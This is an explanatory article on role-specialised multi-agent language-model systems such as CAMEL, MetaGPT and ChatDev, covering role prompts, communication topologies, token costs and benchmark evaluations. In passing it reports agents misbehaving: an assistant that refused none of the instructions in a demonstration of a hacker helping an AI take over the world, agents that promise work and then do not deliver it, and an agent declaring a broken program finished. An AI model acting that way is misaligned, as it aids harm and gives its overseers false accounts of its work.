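# Role-playing multi-agent systems (CAMEL, MetaGPT) and the principle of dividing responsibilities among agents

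## What role-specialised multi-agent systems are and why they are expected to help

A role-specialised multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task under different instructions. One agent might plan, another write and a third review, passing their work to one another as messages. The agents may all run on the same model, in which case they differ only in their instructions and tools. CAMEL and MetaGPT established the design in 2023. In CAMEL, two agents instruct and answer each other, while in MetaGPT, agents act as a software team and communicate through written documents. Researchers have since built such teams for finance, legal advice, teaching and medical diagnosis (surveyed in Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). These systems are based on the division-of-responsibilities principle, the claim that separate agents with distinct responsibilities handle a complex task better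 than one agent doing everything.

### One agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a likely next token (a unit of text roughly as long as a short word), appends it and repeats the process with the longer passage. Developers usually measure the cost of running a model by the number of tokens it reads and writes. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a research assistant with a context window of 200,000 tokens. The system cut off any text beyond that limit.

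A bare language model asked for a Snake game that runs in a browser writes the code in one pass and cannot run it. An agent is a language model in a loop, with instructions, a memory of what it has seen so far and often tools such as web search or code execution. Given the same request, an agent that can execute code writes the game, runs it, reads the error message, changes the faulty line and runs the game again, until it works or the budget runs out.

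Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop as three equations for each step t:

aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history, which begins with the task. The language model supplies π, the rule that turns a history into an action aₜ. E is the environment, which returns an observation oₜ, such as an error message. The sign ⊕ means that the system appends the action and the observation to the history. Every draft, search result and failed attempt therefore stays in the history, so a single agent can check why it did something ten steps earlier without needing a message. But failed attempts also take up space, and once the history outgrows the context window, part of it must be removed.

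### A team with roles

The Snake request can also be divided among three agents. The planner writes a short specification: the board is 20 by 20 squares, the arrow keys steer the snake, hitting a wall ends the game, and the score appears at the top. The programmer writes code from the specification. The reviewer compares the code with the specification and either approves it or sends back a list of faults. Each transfer of work from one agent to another is called a handoff.

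Role prompts turn three copies of a model into a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. A role prompt is a set of standing instructions that tells an agent which part it plays and what it may and may not do. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a contract. A MUST clause assigns a function, such as breaking the problem into steps, and a MUST NOT clause withholds one, such as stating the final answer. The prohibitions keep the work divided, because without them the planner could write the whole program and hand it to the programmer, who would then write it again.

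Some role prompts differ very little. In one team from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), every worker's prompt starts with "You are a role-specialized assistant", and only the role name and a few instructions differ. Elsewhere, roles also differ in their tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a code interpreter and a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) for the coder and a test runner for the tester, while the planner and the reviewer get no tools and only reason. This difference matters for any comparison, because an agent with a test runner can find out things that no prompt wording would reveal.

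A multi-agent system is role-specialised when at least two agents have their own histories, their role prompts assign them different functions, and the output of one enters the history of another during a single task. The role prompts do not describe the system completely. Yang and colleagues also specify the order in which the agents act, who sends messages to whom, and which parts of the record each agent can see. For example, two reviewers with identical role prompts will catch different mistakes if one sees the user's original request and the other sees only the planner's specification.

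Researchers on software agents formally defined roles about twenty years before language models could play them. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) proposes Moise+, a notation in which a role is a set of constraints that an agent ought to follow once it joins a group in that role. The structural part of the notation lists the roles and states who may know of, communicate with or command whom. The functional part breaks a common goal into subgoals and bundles these into missions. The deontic part links the two by stating which role may, or must, take on which mission. In the paper's example of a soccer team, the goalkeeper may start a rehearsed attack, and once it starts, the midfielders must get the ball to the attackers.

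*An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* (Dignum, Dignum and Meyer, 2004) describes OperA, which adds a social contract between the organisation and the agent that takes up a role. An earlier version of the model, in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), likens this to a labour contract and allows the organisation to punish a breach. Against that background, Yang and colleagues call the role prompt of a language-model agent a degenerate case. The prompt still contains duties and prohibitions, but they are written as ordinary prose and nothing makes them binding.

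### Voting, debate, tools and subagents

Other designs also use many model calls on one task. In voting, identical copies answer the same question separately and the most common answer wins. For Snake, five copies would write five complete games and a selection rule would keep one. This can help without any roles, because independent mistakes tend to differ. Kim and colleagues attribute the steady gains of larger teams on tests with no environment to interact with to this effect, up to 89% with five agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

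In a debate, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, but they all have the same job. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, a method that draws several answers from one model and takes the most common one.

A single agent with tools can also plan, program, test and review its own game in turn. Kim and colleagues count this as a single-agent system, no matter how many tools it uses or how often it criticises its own output, because everything happens in one loop. A multi-agent team has to outperform this system, which is a much stronger baseline than a bare language model that answers in one pass.

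The arrangement closest to a role-specialised team is a lead agent with subagents. In Anthropic's research assistant, the lead agent reads the query, plans the work and creates subagents, each with its own context window. It gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and limits on its task. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead agent then either writes up the results or creates more subagents. The lead agent divides the work while the system runs, whereas a designer writes the roles of a team like MetaGPT's beforehand. A lead agent also tends to divide work by part of the product rather than by type of work. Given the Snake request, it might assign the graphics to one subagent and the sound to another, and each would plan, write and check its own part.

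In practice the two designs overlap. Claude Code, a programming agent, has subagents with descriptions, and according to Anthropic's documentation the main agent delegates a task to a subagent when the task matches its description. Such a description functions much like a role written in advance. To deal with this overlap, the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes static roles, which the designer specifies before the task starts, from roles that emerge and change during the run.

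### Who may send messages to whom

A designer can choose the pattern of communication, the topology, separately from the roles. Kim and colleagues compare four:

- Independent: the agents work alone and send their results only to an aggregator, which combines them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator, meaning a coordinating agent, exchanges messages with every worker, and the workers do not write to one another.
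- Decentralised: every agent can write to every other.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who also have some direct links among themselves.

The Snake team is a simple chain with a return path from reviewer to programmer, and many real teams have this shape. Liu and colleagues call the one-way version a cascading pipeline. A team's structure affects how much its agents communicate, because the number of channels grows at different rates. An orchestrator with n workers needs n channels, while a decentralised team of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs that can talk, or ten pairs for five agents and forty-five for ten.

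### The principle as an argument

Advocates of agent teams hope for gains like those Adam Smith described in *Of The Division of Labor* (1776). His example was a pin workshop that split the trade into about eighteen operations. Ten men there made some 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, while an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty. Smith attributed the gain to the dexterity that comes from doing one thing, the time saved by not changing jobs, and machines, many of which the specialised workmen invented. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents with distinct roles complement one another, duplicate less work and reach results "that surpass those of a single, general-purpose agent".

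That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The role premise: a role prompt makes a model better at the kind of work the role names.
2. The splitting premise: the task divides in such a way that each agent has less to attend to, or that several parts can run at the same time.
3. The handoff premise: what each agent needs to know survives the passage from one agent to the next.
4. The checking premise: a separate checker catches errors that the maker misses.

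Even if all four hold, the team is better than a single agent only when the gains exceed the coordination overhead, which is the extra computation the team uses for messages and management.

Smith's workshop supports the role premise less than it seems to, because the pin-makers grew dexterous through practice, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs. A programmer agent is no more skilled after writing its hundredth game than after its first, and a role prompt can only bring out ability that the model already has. Developers can also train agents for particular roles, as in several systems that Liu and colleagues describe, but training is a separate step and more expensive than writing a prompt.

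The splitting premise is closer to Smith's point about changing jobs. The programmer in the Snake team never sees the ideas that the planner discarded, and the reviewer never sees the programmer's failed attempts, so each works from a shorter and cleaner history. Claude Code's documentation gives this as a reason to use subagents, which keep exploratory work out of the main conversation. The split doesn't save the Snake team time, because the programmer has to wait for the specification and the reviewer for the code. In a larger game, agents could work on separate menus, levels and music in parallel.

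When each agent sees a shorter history, a handoff may leave out something the next agent needs. For example, a planner might decide that hitting the wall ends a Snake game but leave that rule out of the specification. The programmer may then let the snake reappear on the opposite side, and a reviewer who sees only the specification has no grounds to object. Kim and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off. A single agent keeps one continuous memory, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it.

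A classic bug in Snake illustrates the checking premise. Two quick key presses between screen updates can turn the snake back into its own neck and end the game. A programmer agent that missed this case while writing the code may well miss it again when rereading it. A reviewer with a fresh history and instructions to look for faults has a better chance of catching it, though it may miss the same bug if the same model plays both roles. The review fixes the game only if the objection reaches the programmer and the programmer acts on it.

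These premises are not equally necessary. Better work from agents in assigned roles, lighter or parallel workloads, and independent checking are each possible gains, and any one of them could justify a team if the gain were large enough. Reliable handoffs bring no gain of their own, but the other three depend on them. A team might therefore outperform a single agent even if assigning roles does not improve the agents' work.

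Overhead then decides the balance. Kim and colleagues define it as

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

where T is the number of reasoning turns a system takes. In their experiments it came to 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid ones. Anthropic's own usage data, counted in tokens, show agents using about four times as much as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as much, which puts a team at nearly four times the cost of one agent.

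Economists have a model of the same balance. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper that first appeared in 1992, write the net output per member of a team of n specialists as

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the benefit of specialising, which depends on general knowledge H and on team size, and C is the cost per member of coordinating the specialists, which rises as the team grows. A team should expand until one more specialist adds as much to the cost as to the benefit. It reaches that point at a smaller size when the work is hard to divide. Becker and Murphy observe that a historian who specialised in only a few years of history would know those years better, but would have to keep consulting other historians because events continue from one period into the next.

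In Becker and Murphy's worked example, the benefit of dividing labour is B = A·H^γ·n^θ, where H is general knowledge, n is the size of the team, A and γ are constants, and θ measures how much skill a worker gains from time invested in a narrow task. They assume that all workers start out identical, as copies of a model do, and become different by specialising. If θ is zero, the benefit stops growing with the size of the team while the cost of coordination keeps rising, so the best team has one member. This applies to copies of a model that gain no dexterity from specialising. Any benefit that offsets their overhead has to come from the prompt itself, from giving each agent less to handle, from working in parallel, or from having one agent check another's work.

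## CAMEL: two agents that instruct and answer each other

CAMEL divides work almost entirely through prompts. Its two agents run on the same model, have no tools, and take turns rather than working in parallel. Both read the whole conversation, so neither has less to read than a single agent would. Any gain must therefore come from the role prompts and the way the conversation proceeds.

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) uses a second agent to steer a chatbot so that a person doesn't have to. A chatbot is useful on a long task only if someone knows what to ask next, and a person who knows nothing about trading would struggle to direct one towards a working trading program.

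### From an idea to a program

In the paper's main example, a person wants to develop a trading bot for the stock market and picks two roles for the job, a stock trader and a Python programmer. A helper agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a specific task. Its prompt contains the idea, the two roles and a word limit, and asks it to be creative. The specifier comes up with a bot that scans social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades on the result. It therefore chooses the trading strategy, which the person had not specified, before the stock trader sends any messages. The prompts for the trader and the programmer then include this task and an instruction never to forget it.

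Chat models learn to play an assistant that answers a human user, and CAMEL keeps these two names. The stock trader is the AI user, which plans the work and gives instructions. The programmer is the AI assistant, which carries them out. Li and colleagues write Mₜ for the history, meaning all the pairs of instructions and solutions up to step t. The next round is then

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

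Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

U and A are the same language model with different role prompts. U reads the whole history and writes the instruction Iₜ₊₁. A reads the history and the new instruction and writes the solution Sₜ₊₁. The new pair joins the history, and the next round begins.

In the trading example, the AI user first instructs the assistant to install the necessary Python libraries, and the assistant replies with the commands. The next instructions cover the import statements and the Twitter login details. Most of the later ones are for a single small function, such as one that scores the mood of a tweet or fetches a share price. In the fourteenth instruction, the AI user asks for the loop that joins the functions, and it declares the task done after the assistant answers.

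The finished program does not work. The assistant wrote a function named execute_trade that takes three values and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Two instructions later it wrote another execute_trade, which takes seven values and places an order. In Python the later definition replaces the earlier one, so when the final loop calls the function with three values, the program stops with an error. The loop never uses the function for historical prices, which the AI user also requested.

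An agent that could run code would probably have found the clash within a minute, but CAMEL's AI user gets back only text from the same model after each instruction.

CAMEL also has an optional critic. The AI user proposes several possible next messages, and the critic picks one and gives its reasons. The assistant's replies are chosen the same way, so the conversation becomes a search through a tree of possible continuations. The critic's prompt requires it to choose one of the options. In one demonstration, a critic in the role of a professor chose among the suggestions of a postdoc and a PhD student who were drafting a research proposal. A person can also act as the critic. The evaluation covered conversations between two agents, so it did not test whether the critic helps.

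### Inception prompting

Li and colleagues call their method inception prompting, a name that recalls the film *Inception*, which their paper quotes. People write prompts only before the conversation starts, and after that the two agents prompt each other.

In each role prompt, "I" refers to the other agent. The programmer's prompt opens "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader", and the trader's prompt uses the same opening with the roles swapped. Most of the remaining clauses each guard against a specific problem.

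| Clause | Whose prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Assistant | Keeps the assistant from taking over and giving the orders |
| Decline an instruction that is impossible, immoral or illegal, and explain why | Assistant | Prevents harmful, false or misleading answers |
| Start with "Solution:" and give specific implementations and examples | Assistant | Keeps the format constant and rules out vague replies |
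| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Keeps the conversation moving |
| Give instructions only in two fixed forms, with an input or without one | AI user | Makes the exchange reusable as training data |
| Reply with an end-of-task marker once the task is solved, and not before | AI user | Stops the conversation |

Hardly any of the prompt concerns trading or programming. The trader's expertise appears as a job title, and the rest is a protocol for two chatbots that sets who speaks when, in what form, and how to stop. CAMEL has plenty of what Yang and colleagues call MUST and MUST NOT clauses, but these divide the conversation between the agents more than they divide knowledge.

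The protocol also limits how much checking the AI user can do. The AI user's prompt forbids questions and allows only the next instruction and its input. The AI user can still request a correction, but nothing in the prompt requires it to look for faults, and in the trading example it went straight from each function to the next. The assistant also did not reliably follow the clause on declining instructions. In a demonstration where a hacker helped a powerful AI system take control of the world, the assistant refused none of the instructions.

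### Four failures and five stopping rules

Li and colleagues ran their agents on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and found four recurring failures, fewer than later catalogues of multi-agent failures list. One was role flipping, in which the assistant starts giving instructions and the AI user follows them. In one conversation about checking translations, the assistant demanded the next document, and the AI user apologised that, as an AI language model, it had no access to the documents.

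Sometimes the assistant repeated its instruction instead of carrying it out. When the AI user wanted an exercise to help actors take direction, the assistant announced an exercise and then copied out the request. It also gave what the researchers call flake replies, in which it promised to do something, such as produce a script, and then didn't. In other conversations, the two agents repeatedly thanked each other and wished each other a good day. In one of these, they kept saying goodbye even after the assistant remarked that they seemed to be stuck in a loop.

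The prompts reduce these failures without removing them, so Li and colleagues added rules that end a conversation from outside. It stops when

- the AI user gives no instruction for three rounds,
- the assistant gives an instruction, which counts as role flipping,
- the AI user sends the end-of-task marker,
- either agent reaches the model's token limit, or
- the conversation reaches 40 messages.

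Only the end-of-task marker indicates success, and it reflects only the AI user's judgement. Conversations usually ended for other reasons. The researchers generated two large collections of conversations: AI Society, which covers tasks from many occupations, and Code, which covers programming. Conversations in AI Society most often stopped because the assistant had given an instruction, while those in Code most often reached the token limit, because programs take up a lot of space.

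Changing the prompts mostly replaced one problem with another. When the prompts left out the phrases "Solution:" and "Next request.", more AI Society conversations reached the end-of-task marker and fewer ended in a role flip, but the number of empty promises rose considerably. The same happened when a planner gave both agents a list of subtasks in advance.

Role flipping also occurs in models newer than gpt-3.5-turbo. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, mostly buyers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and supplies, on models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the model, one agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner in 5% to 70% of conversations, on average around the eighth turn. GPT-5 did best. Explicit warnings in the prompt, like CAMEL's "Never flip roles!", did not solve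 the problem, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% whatever the wording. A reply format that required the agent to state its role each time worked better and reduced the rate to 9% in the GPT and Claude models.

Unlike buyers and sellers, CAMEL's two agents share a goal, so these rates do not apply to them directly. The same drift was much rarer in a medical consultation, where doctor and patient have no competing interests. Buyers also lost their role more often than sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training prepares models mainly for the business's side of a conversation. This finding is relevant to CAMEL because its AI user has to play the human side throughout.

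### Why long conversations are expensive

Li and colleagues gave cost as one reason for limiting conversations to 40 messages. If the agents kept thanking each other instead of stopping, the conversation could run to thousands of model calls and cost hundreds of dollars. Long conversations are expensive because a language model has no memory between calls, so an agent must reread the whole conversation before writing each message.

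Suppose a conversation has N messages of m tokens each. The agent that writes message k first reads the k − 1 messages before it. Over the whole conversation the two agents together read

m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = m × N(N − 1)/2

tokens. For 40 messages of 200 tokens this gives 200 × 780 = 156,000 tokens read in order to write 8,000, and that leaves out the role prompts, which each agent also rereads every time. With 80 messages the agents would write 16,000 tokens and read 632,000. Twice the output takes about four times the reading, which is what it means for the cost to grow with the square of the length.

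Prompt caching has since made rereading cheaper. When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its earlier computation and charges roughly a tenth of the normal price for that text (*Silent and Costly*, 2026). CAMEL's agents cannot share a cache, since their requests begin with different role prompts, but each can reuse its own. In the example of 40 messages, 140,600 of the 156,000 tokens were already read by the same agent on an earlier turn. With those tokens at a tenth of the price, the reading would cost about as much as 29,000 tokens without caching.

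The discounted cost of rereading cached history still grows with the square of the run's length, so it makes up most of the cost of long runs. In the recorded agent runs analyzed in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), cached rereading rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in one set and from 30% to 73% in another as the context grew. With 100,000 tokens of history, even a simple text search can cost as much as reading 10,000 new tokens.

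Capping the history keeps the total number of tokens read from growing with the square of the number of turns. With the context limited to W tokens, n turns require reading at most n × W tokens. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives an example with 500 tokens per turn and a cap of 4,000, in which resending the full history requires reading about six times as many tokens after 100 turns and thirteen times as many after 200. The drawback of a cap is that the system must decide what to drop.

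Token use also grows quadratically for a single agent that keeps every step in its history, so teamwork does not cause the growth. But CAMEL does not reduce it, because both agents read the whole conversation. If two agents each did half of the job in a separate conversation of 20 messages, they would read 76,000 tokens in total, about half as many as in the shared conversation. This works only if neither agent needs to know what happened in the other's conversation.

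### What the evaluation measured

To evaluate the conversations' results, Li and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from AI Society and 100 from Code. For each task, GPT-4, a stronger model than the one playing the two roles, condensed the conversation into a single solution. They compared this solution with one that gpt-3.5-turbo wrote for the same task in a single response. For the AI Society tasks, people viewed the two solutions side by side, without knowing which was which, and cast 453 votes. GPT-4 also judged both sets of tasks. It was the only judge in two further comparisons, which tested CAMEL against a single answer for which the model had to think step by step, and against a version of CAMEL with most of the protocol cut from its prompts.

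| CAMEL against | Judge | CAMEL better | Rival better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot answer, AI Society | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| One-shot answer, AI Society | GPT-4 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| One-shot answer, Code | GPT-4 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| CAMEL with shortened prompts | GPT-4 | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The margins are large, and the human judges and GPT-4 agree, but it is much less clear that the roles produced these margins, because CAMEL had several other advantages over the one-shot answer. It could use far more computation, with up to 40 messages against one. It worked through the task in pieces, with a new instruction for each. GPT-4 also rewrote CAMEL's solution before the judges saw it, but did not rewrite the one-shot answer. Li and colleagues had sensible reasons for the rewriting, since GPT-4 could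 take in a longer text and the new version hid the conversational format from the judges. But when GPT-4 was also the judge, it was comparing a text it had written with one it had not.

The judging also favoured long answers. GPT-4's instructions listed the level of detail among the qualities to reward, and human judges may prefer a longer answer even when it is no better. In one sample task, a doctor advised an artist on planning medical illustrations of the digestive system. The one-shot answer only restated the task in a paragraph. CAMEL's solution described the organs and listed ten common disorders, and it was clearly more useful, although it didn't plan any pictures. In another sample, a filmmaker needed a tool that suggests cuts in complex footage. CAMEL delivered scripts that split a video into frames and track faces, and the one-shot answer gave six general steps, but neither suggested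 any cuts.

The Code result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 judged the programs by reading them. Li and colleagues left people out of that comparison because code is hard to assess without running it, and the same is true for a model. The trading bot looks like a complete program, and a judge who did not run it could easily miss that two functions share a name.

The comparison with shortened prompts comes closest to separating the effect of the job titles from that of the protocol. Both versions assigned the same two roles, told the agents not to flip them, and included the end-of-task marker. Both produced conversations from which GPT-4 extracted a solution. The shortened prompts left out the rules that one agent instructs and the other solves, one step at a time, with specific answers in a fixed format. GPT-4 preferred the full version three times out of four, about the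 same margin as over the one-shot answer. So the protocol contributed a good deal beyond the job titles. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the importance of well-designed prompts, though they present the main result as evidence for cooperation between agents.

CAMEL's evaluation does not compare the pair with a single agent following the same protocol. That agent would write its own next instruction, carry it out, continue for as many steps as the pair, and have GPT-4 tidy up the result. If it did as well as the pair, the gain would come from working in steps, and the second agent would be a convenient way to make the model do so. Later researchers have run equal-compute comparisons on other teams, but CAMEL's evaluation includes none.

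### Training data and the later project

CAMEL also generated conversations as data, and the paper's evaluation covers this use as much as task solving. For the AI Society dataset, a model listed 50 roles for the assistant and 50 for the AI user, from accountant to zoologist, and then invented ten tasks for each pair. This gave 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 conversations with hardly any human work. Because the instructions followed fixed forms, each instruction and its solution could serve directly as a training example.

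Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on AI Society, Code, and sets of mathematics and science problems. The share of HumanEval exercises it solved on the first attempt rose from 10.5% to 14.0%, and the share it solved within 100 attempts rose from 36.5% to 57.9%. GPT-4 wrote the mathematics and science examples without role-playing, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the role-played conversations alone.

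CAMEL-AI, the open-source project that grew out of the paper, offers role-playing as a ready-made component of a programming library. In its tutorial, the same stock trader directs the same Python programmer, with GPT-4o mini as the default model and a limit of ten turns. The project also produced OWL, a 2025 framework that gives agents tools, so a role-playing pair can test whether its code runs.

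*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested OWL's role-playing method on GAIA, a set of questions that usually require tools to answer. It compared this method with a simpler one of its own, a loop that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and gave both the same tools and a limit of 12 turns. With GPT-4.1, the role-playing method answered 33.9% of the 165 questions correctly and used about 84,600 tokens per question, while the simpler loop answered 46.1% correctly with about 31,300. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both answered 26.7% correctly, and the role-playing method again used more tokens, about 64,200 per question against 36,900.

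Huang and colleagues simplified OWL to save money by allowing fewer retries and limiting web browsing more tightly, and they attribute 45% of its failures with GPT-4.1 to tool-use errors. The full version might do better, but the simpler loop had the same browsing limits, and the conversation between roles gave OWL no advantage that made up for its extra tokens.

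## MetaGPT: a software team that works through written documents

MetaGPT simulates a software company in which five agents have separate jobs and communicate through documents. The agent that programs can run its code, whereas CAMEL's two agents share one conversation and cannot run the code they write. The Chinese company DeepWisdom released MetaGPT as open-source software in June 2023. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, explains the design.

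Hong and colleagues wanted to prevent two problems in conversations between agents. One is idle chatter, such as a product manager greeting an architect, who replies by asking about lunch. The other is what they call cascading hallucinations, where one agent invents a detail and later agents build on it, making the mistake worse.

MetaGPT takes its remedy from human companies, which use standard operating procedures (SOPs). An SOP is a fixed sequence of steps that states who produces which document for whom. In a software firm, for example, the requirements are written before anyone designs the system, and the design is ready before anyone programs. MetaGPT builds such a procedure into its prompts, and its package page gives the project's motto as "Code = SOP(Team)". Each role prompt contains a name, a job profile, a goal and constraints, and each role has to deliver its work in a set format.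 The roles also have different tools. The Product Manager can search the web, and the Engineer can execute code.

### One request, five roles

In the paper's example, a user's one-line request for a Python drawing program passes through five roles in a fixed order.

| Role | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The user's request | Product requirements document: goals, user stories, competing products, list of requirements |
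| Architect | Requirements document | System design: technical approach, list of files, data structures and interfaces, diagram of the calls between parts |
| Project Manager | System design | Task list, with one task for each code file |
| Engineer | Requirements document, system design, task list | Code, file by file |
| QA Engineer | Code | Unit tests and bug fixes |

User stories are one-sentence descriptions of what a user wants and why. Unit tests are small programs that call one piece of code and check its result against the expected one.

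The system design includes an interface definition that sets each function's name and inputs before any agent writes code. This addresses the problem that broke CAMEL's trading bot, where the assistant wrote two functions with the same name but different inputs.

The example documents are detailed, but they probably come from two different runs. The requirements document and system design describe a colour meter, a tool that shows the red, green and blue values of the pixel under the cursor, while the charts, code and finished program belong to the drawing app. In the colour meter's design, the Architect chooses one library for the window and another for reading the screen, and lists the files to write. Under the last heading, which is for anything unclear, the Architect wrote "The requirement is clear to me."

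A document can follow the fixed format and still have the wrong contents. The Product Manager's chart of the drawing app's competitors is titled "Reach and engagement of campaigns", which is a marketing title. The Engineer's file color_picker.py contains a button that opens a colour dialog and stores the user's choice. As printed, the QA Engineer's test file for it would stop with an error because the line that should import the colour picker is only a comment. Beside it is a suggestion to move the colour picker to color_picker.py, where the Engineer had already put it. The tests also set the colour directly instead of pressing the button.

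### The message pool

Each MetaGPT agent publishes its document in a shared message pool that every agent can read, instead of sending it to the other agents directly. Five agents therefore need five connections, one each to the pool, while a decentralised team that links every pair directly needs ten. The Product Manager writes the requirements once, and both the Architect and the Engineer can look them up.

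An agent that read the whole pool would have much the same problem as CAMEL's agents, which reread everything. MetaGPT therefore lets each role subscribe to the kinds of documents it needs. If P is the set of documents in the pool and Dᵢ is the set that role i needs, the role starts work once

Dᵢ ⊆ P

that is, once everything it is waiting for has arrived. In the software, a role names its subscriptions in a single line of code, as DeepWisdom's *agent communication* page shows.

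Suppose each document is m tokens long. If every agent read everything that earlier agents had published, the five agents would read (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)m = 10m tokens. With the inputs in the table above, they read (0 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1)m = 6m, not counting the user's request. The agents probably save more tokens by seeing only finished documents, since the Engineer never reads the Architect's discarded ideas.

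But subscriptions also determine in advance what an agent will not see. A QA Engineer that reads only the code can check that the snake turns left when the player presses the left arrow, but not whether the user asked for a Snake game.

MetaGPT's roles work one after another, like the planner, programmer and reviewer in the Snake team, so the only benefit the split itself can offer is that each agent has less to read.

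### Running the code

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed the code without running it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues then added what they call executable feedback, a loop that works as follows:

1. The Engineer writes code from the requirements and the design.
2. It writes unit tests for the code and runs them.
3. If a test fails, the Engineer reads the error, compares the code with the requirements, the design and its earlier attempts, and corrects it.
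4. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

Unlike a reviewer's opinion, an error message comes from outside the language model. But the Engineer writes the tests itself, so the same misunderstanding can get into both the code and the tests. For example, if the requirements don't say that hitting a wall ends a Snake game, the Engineer may guess wrong and write a test that confirms the guess.

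The original release of MetaGPT divided testing and debugging differently from the MetaGPT paper. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes that version, in which the QA Engineer writes the tests, runs the code and fixes errors for up to five rounds.

### ChatDev's conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company whose agents talk to each other. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, and then into five subtasks. After the design, a programmer writes the code and then completes the unfinished parts. A reviewer then reads the code for faults, and a tester runs it. The researchers call this sequence a chat chain.

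In each subtask, an instructor and an assistant converse using prompts that follow CAMEL's inception prompting. The conversation ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles, including a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a designer and a programmer, and an agent's role may change from one phase to the next.

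CAMEL's prompts forbid the assistant to flip roles, but ChatDev allows this in a controlled way. Before answering, the assistant may ask the instructor for details, such as the exact name of a software library. Qian and colleagues call this communicative dehallucination, because vague instructions often lead the assistant to make things up. Agents use it when they complete, review and test the code.

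ChatDev also limits how much its agents read. They see the whole conversation of the current phase but only the results of earlier phases. If each of the five subtasks ran to 20 messages of m tokens in a separate conversation, the agents would read 5 × 190m = 950m tokens of dialogue. In one conversation of 100 messages, they would read 4,950m. The results passed between phases add to the smaller figure, but by much less than the difference.

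ChatDev, like MetaGPT, passes finished work from stage to stage. In a MetaGPT stage one agent fills in a template, whereas in a ChatDev stage two agents talk until they agree. A document is shorter to read and has a predictable form, but in a conversation an agent can ask a question and get an answer. MetaGPT's Architect can list unclear points under a heading, but by then the Product Manager has finished its work.

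CAMEL and MetaGPT both fix the organisation of their agents in advance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives them as examples of a hard-wired structure, in contrast to AutoGen, a framework in which developers define their own agents and conversations.

### The coding benchmarks

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on the 164 exercises of HumanEval and on 427 short Python exercises from MBPP. Each exercise comes with a description and automatic tests. They measured the pass rate with one attempt per exercise, a special case of

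Pass@k = E[1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

The system writes n solutions to each exercise, of which c are correct. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n solutions, and E is the average over all exercises. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen solutions is correct. For k = 1 it reduces to the average of c/n, the share of solutions that pass.

MetaGPT with GPT-4 reached 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, the best results at the time. Running the code and revising it in a loop added 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

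How much of this came from the team depends on what GPT-4 could do alone. In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues report a relative improvement over GPT-4 of 28.2% on HumanEval. That is (85.9 − 67) / 67, and the 67% comes from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, not from a test under the same conditions. The appendix to the paper contains such tests, with five runs for each way of asking GPT-4:

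| System on HumanEval | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's published figure | 67.0% |
| GPT-4, exercise sent as it stands | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, with a script that picks the code out of the reply | 81.2% |
| GPT-4, with an added instruction to reply only in Python code | 80.0% |
| MetaGPT without running code | 81.7% |
| MetaGPT | 85.9% |

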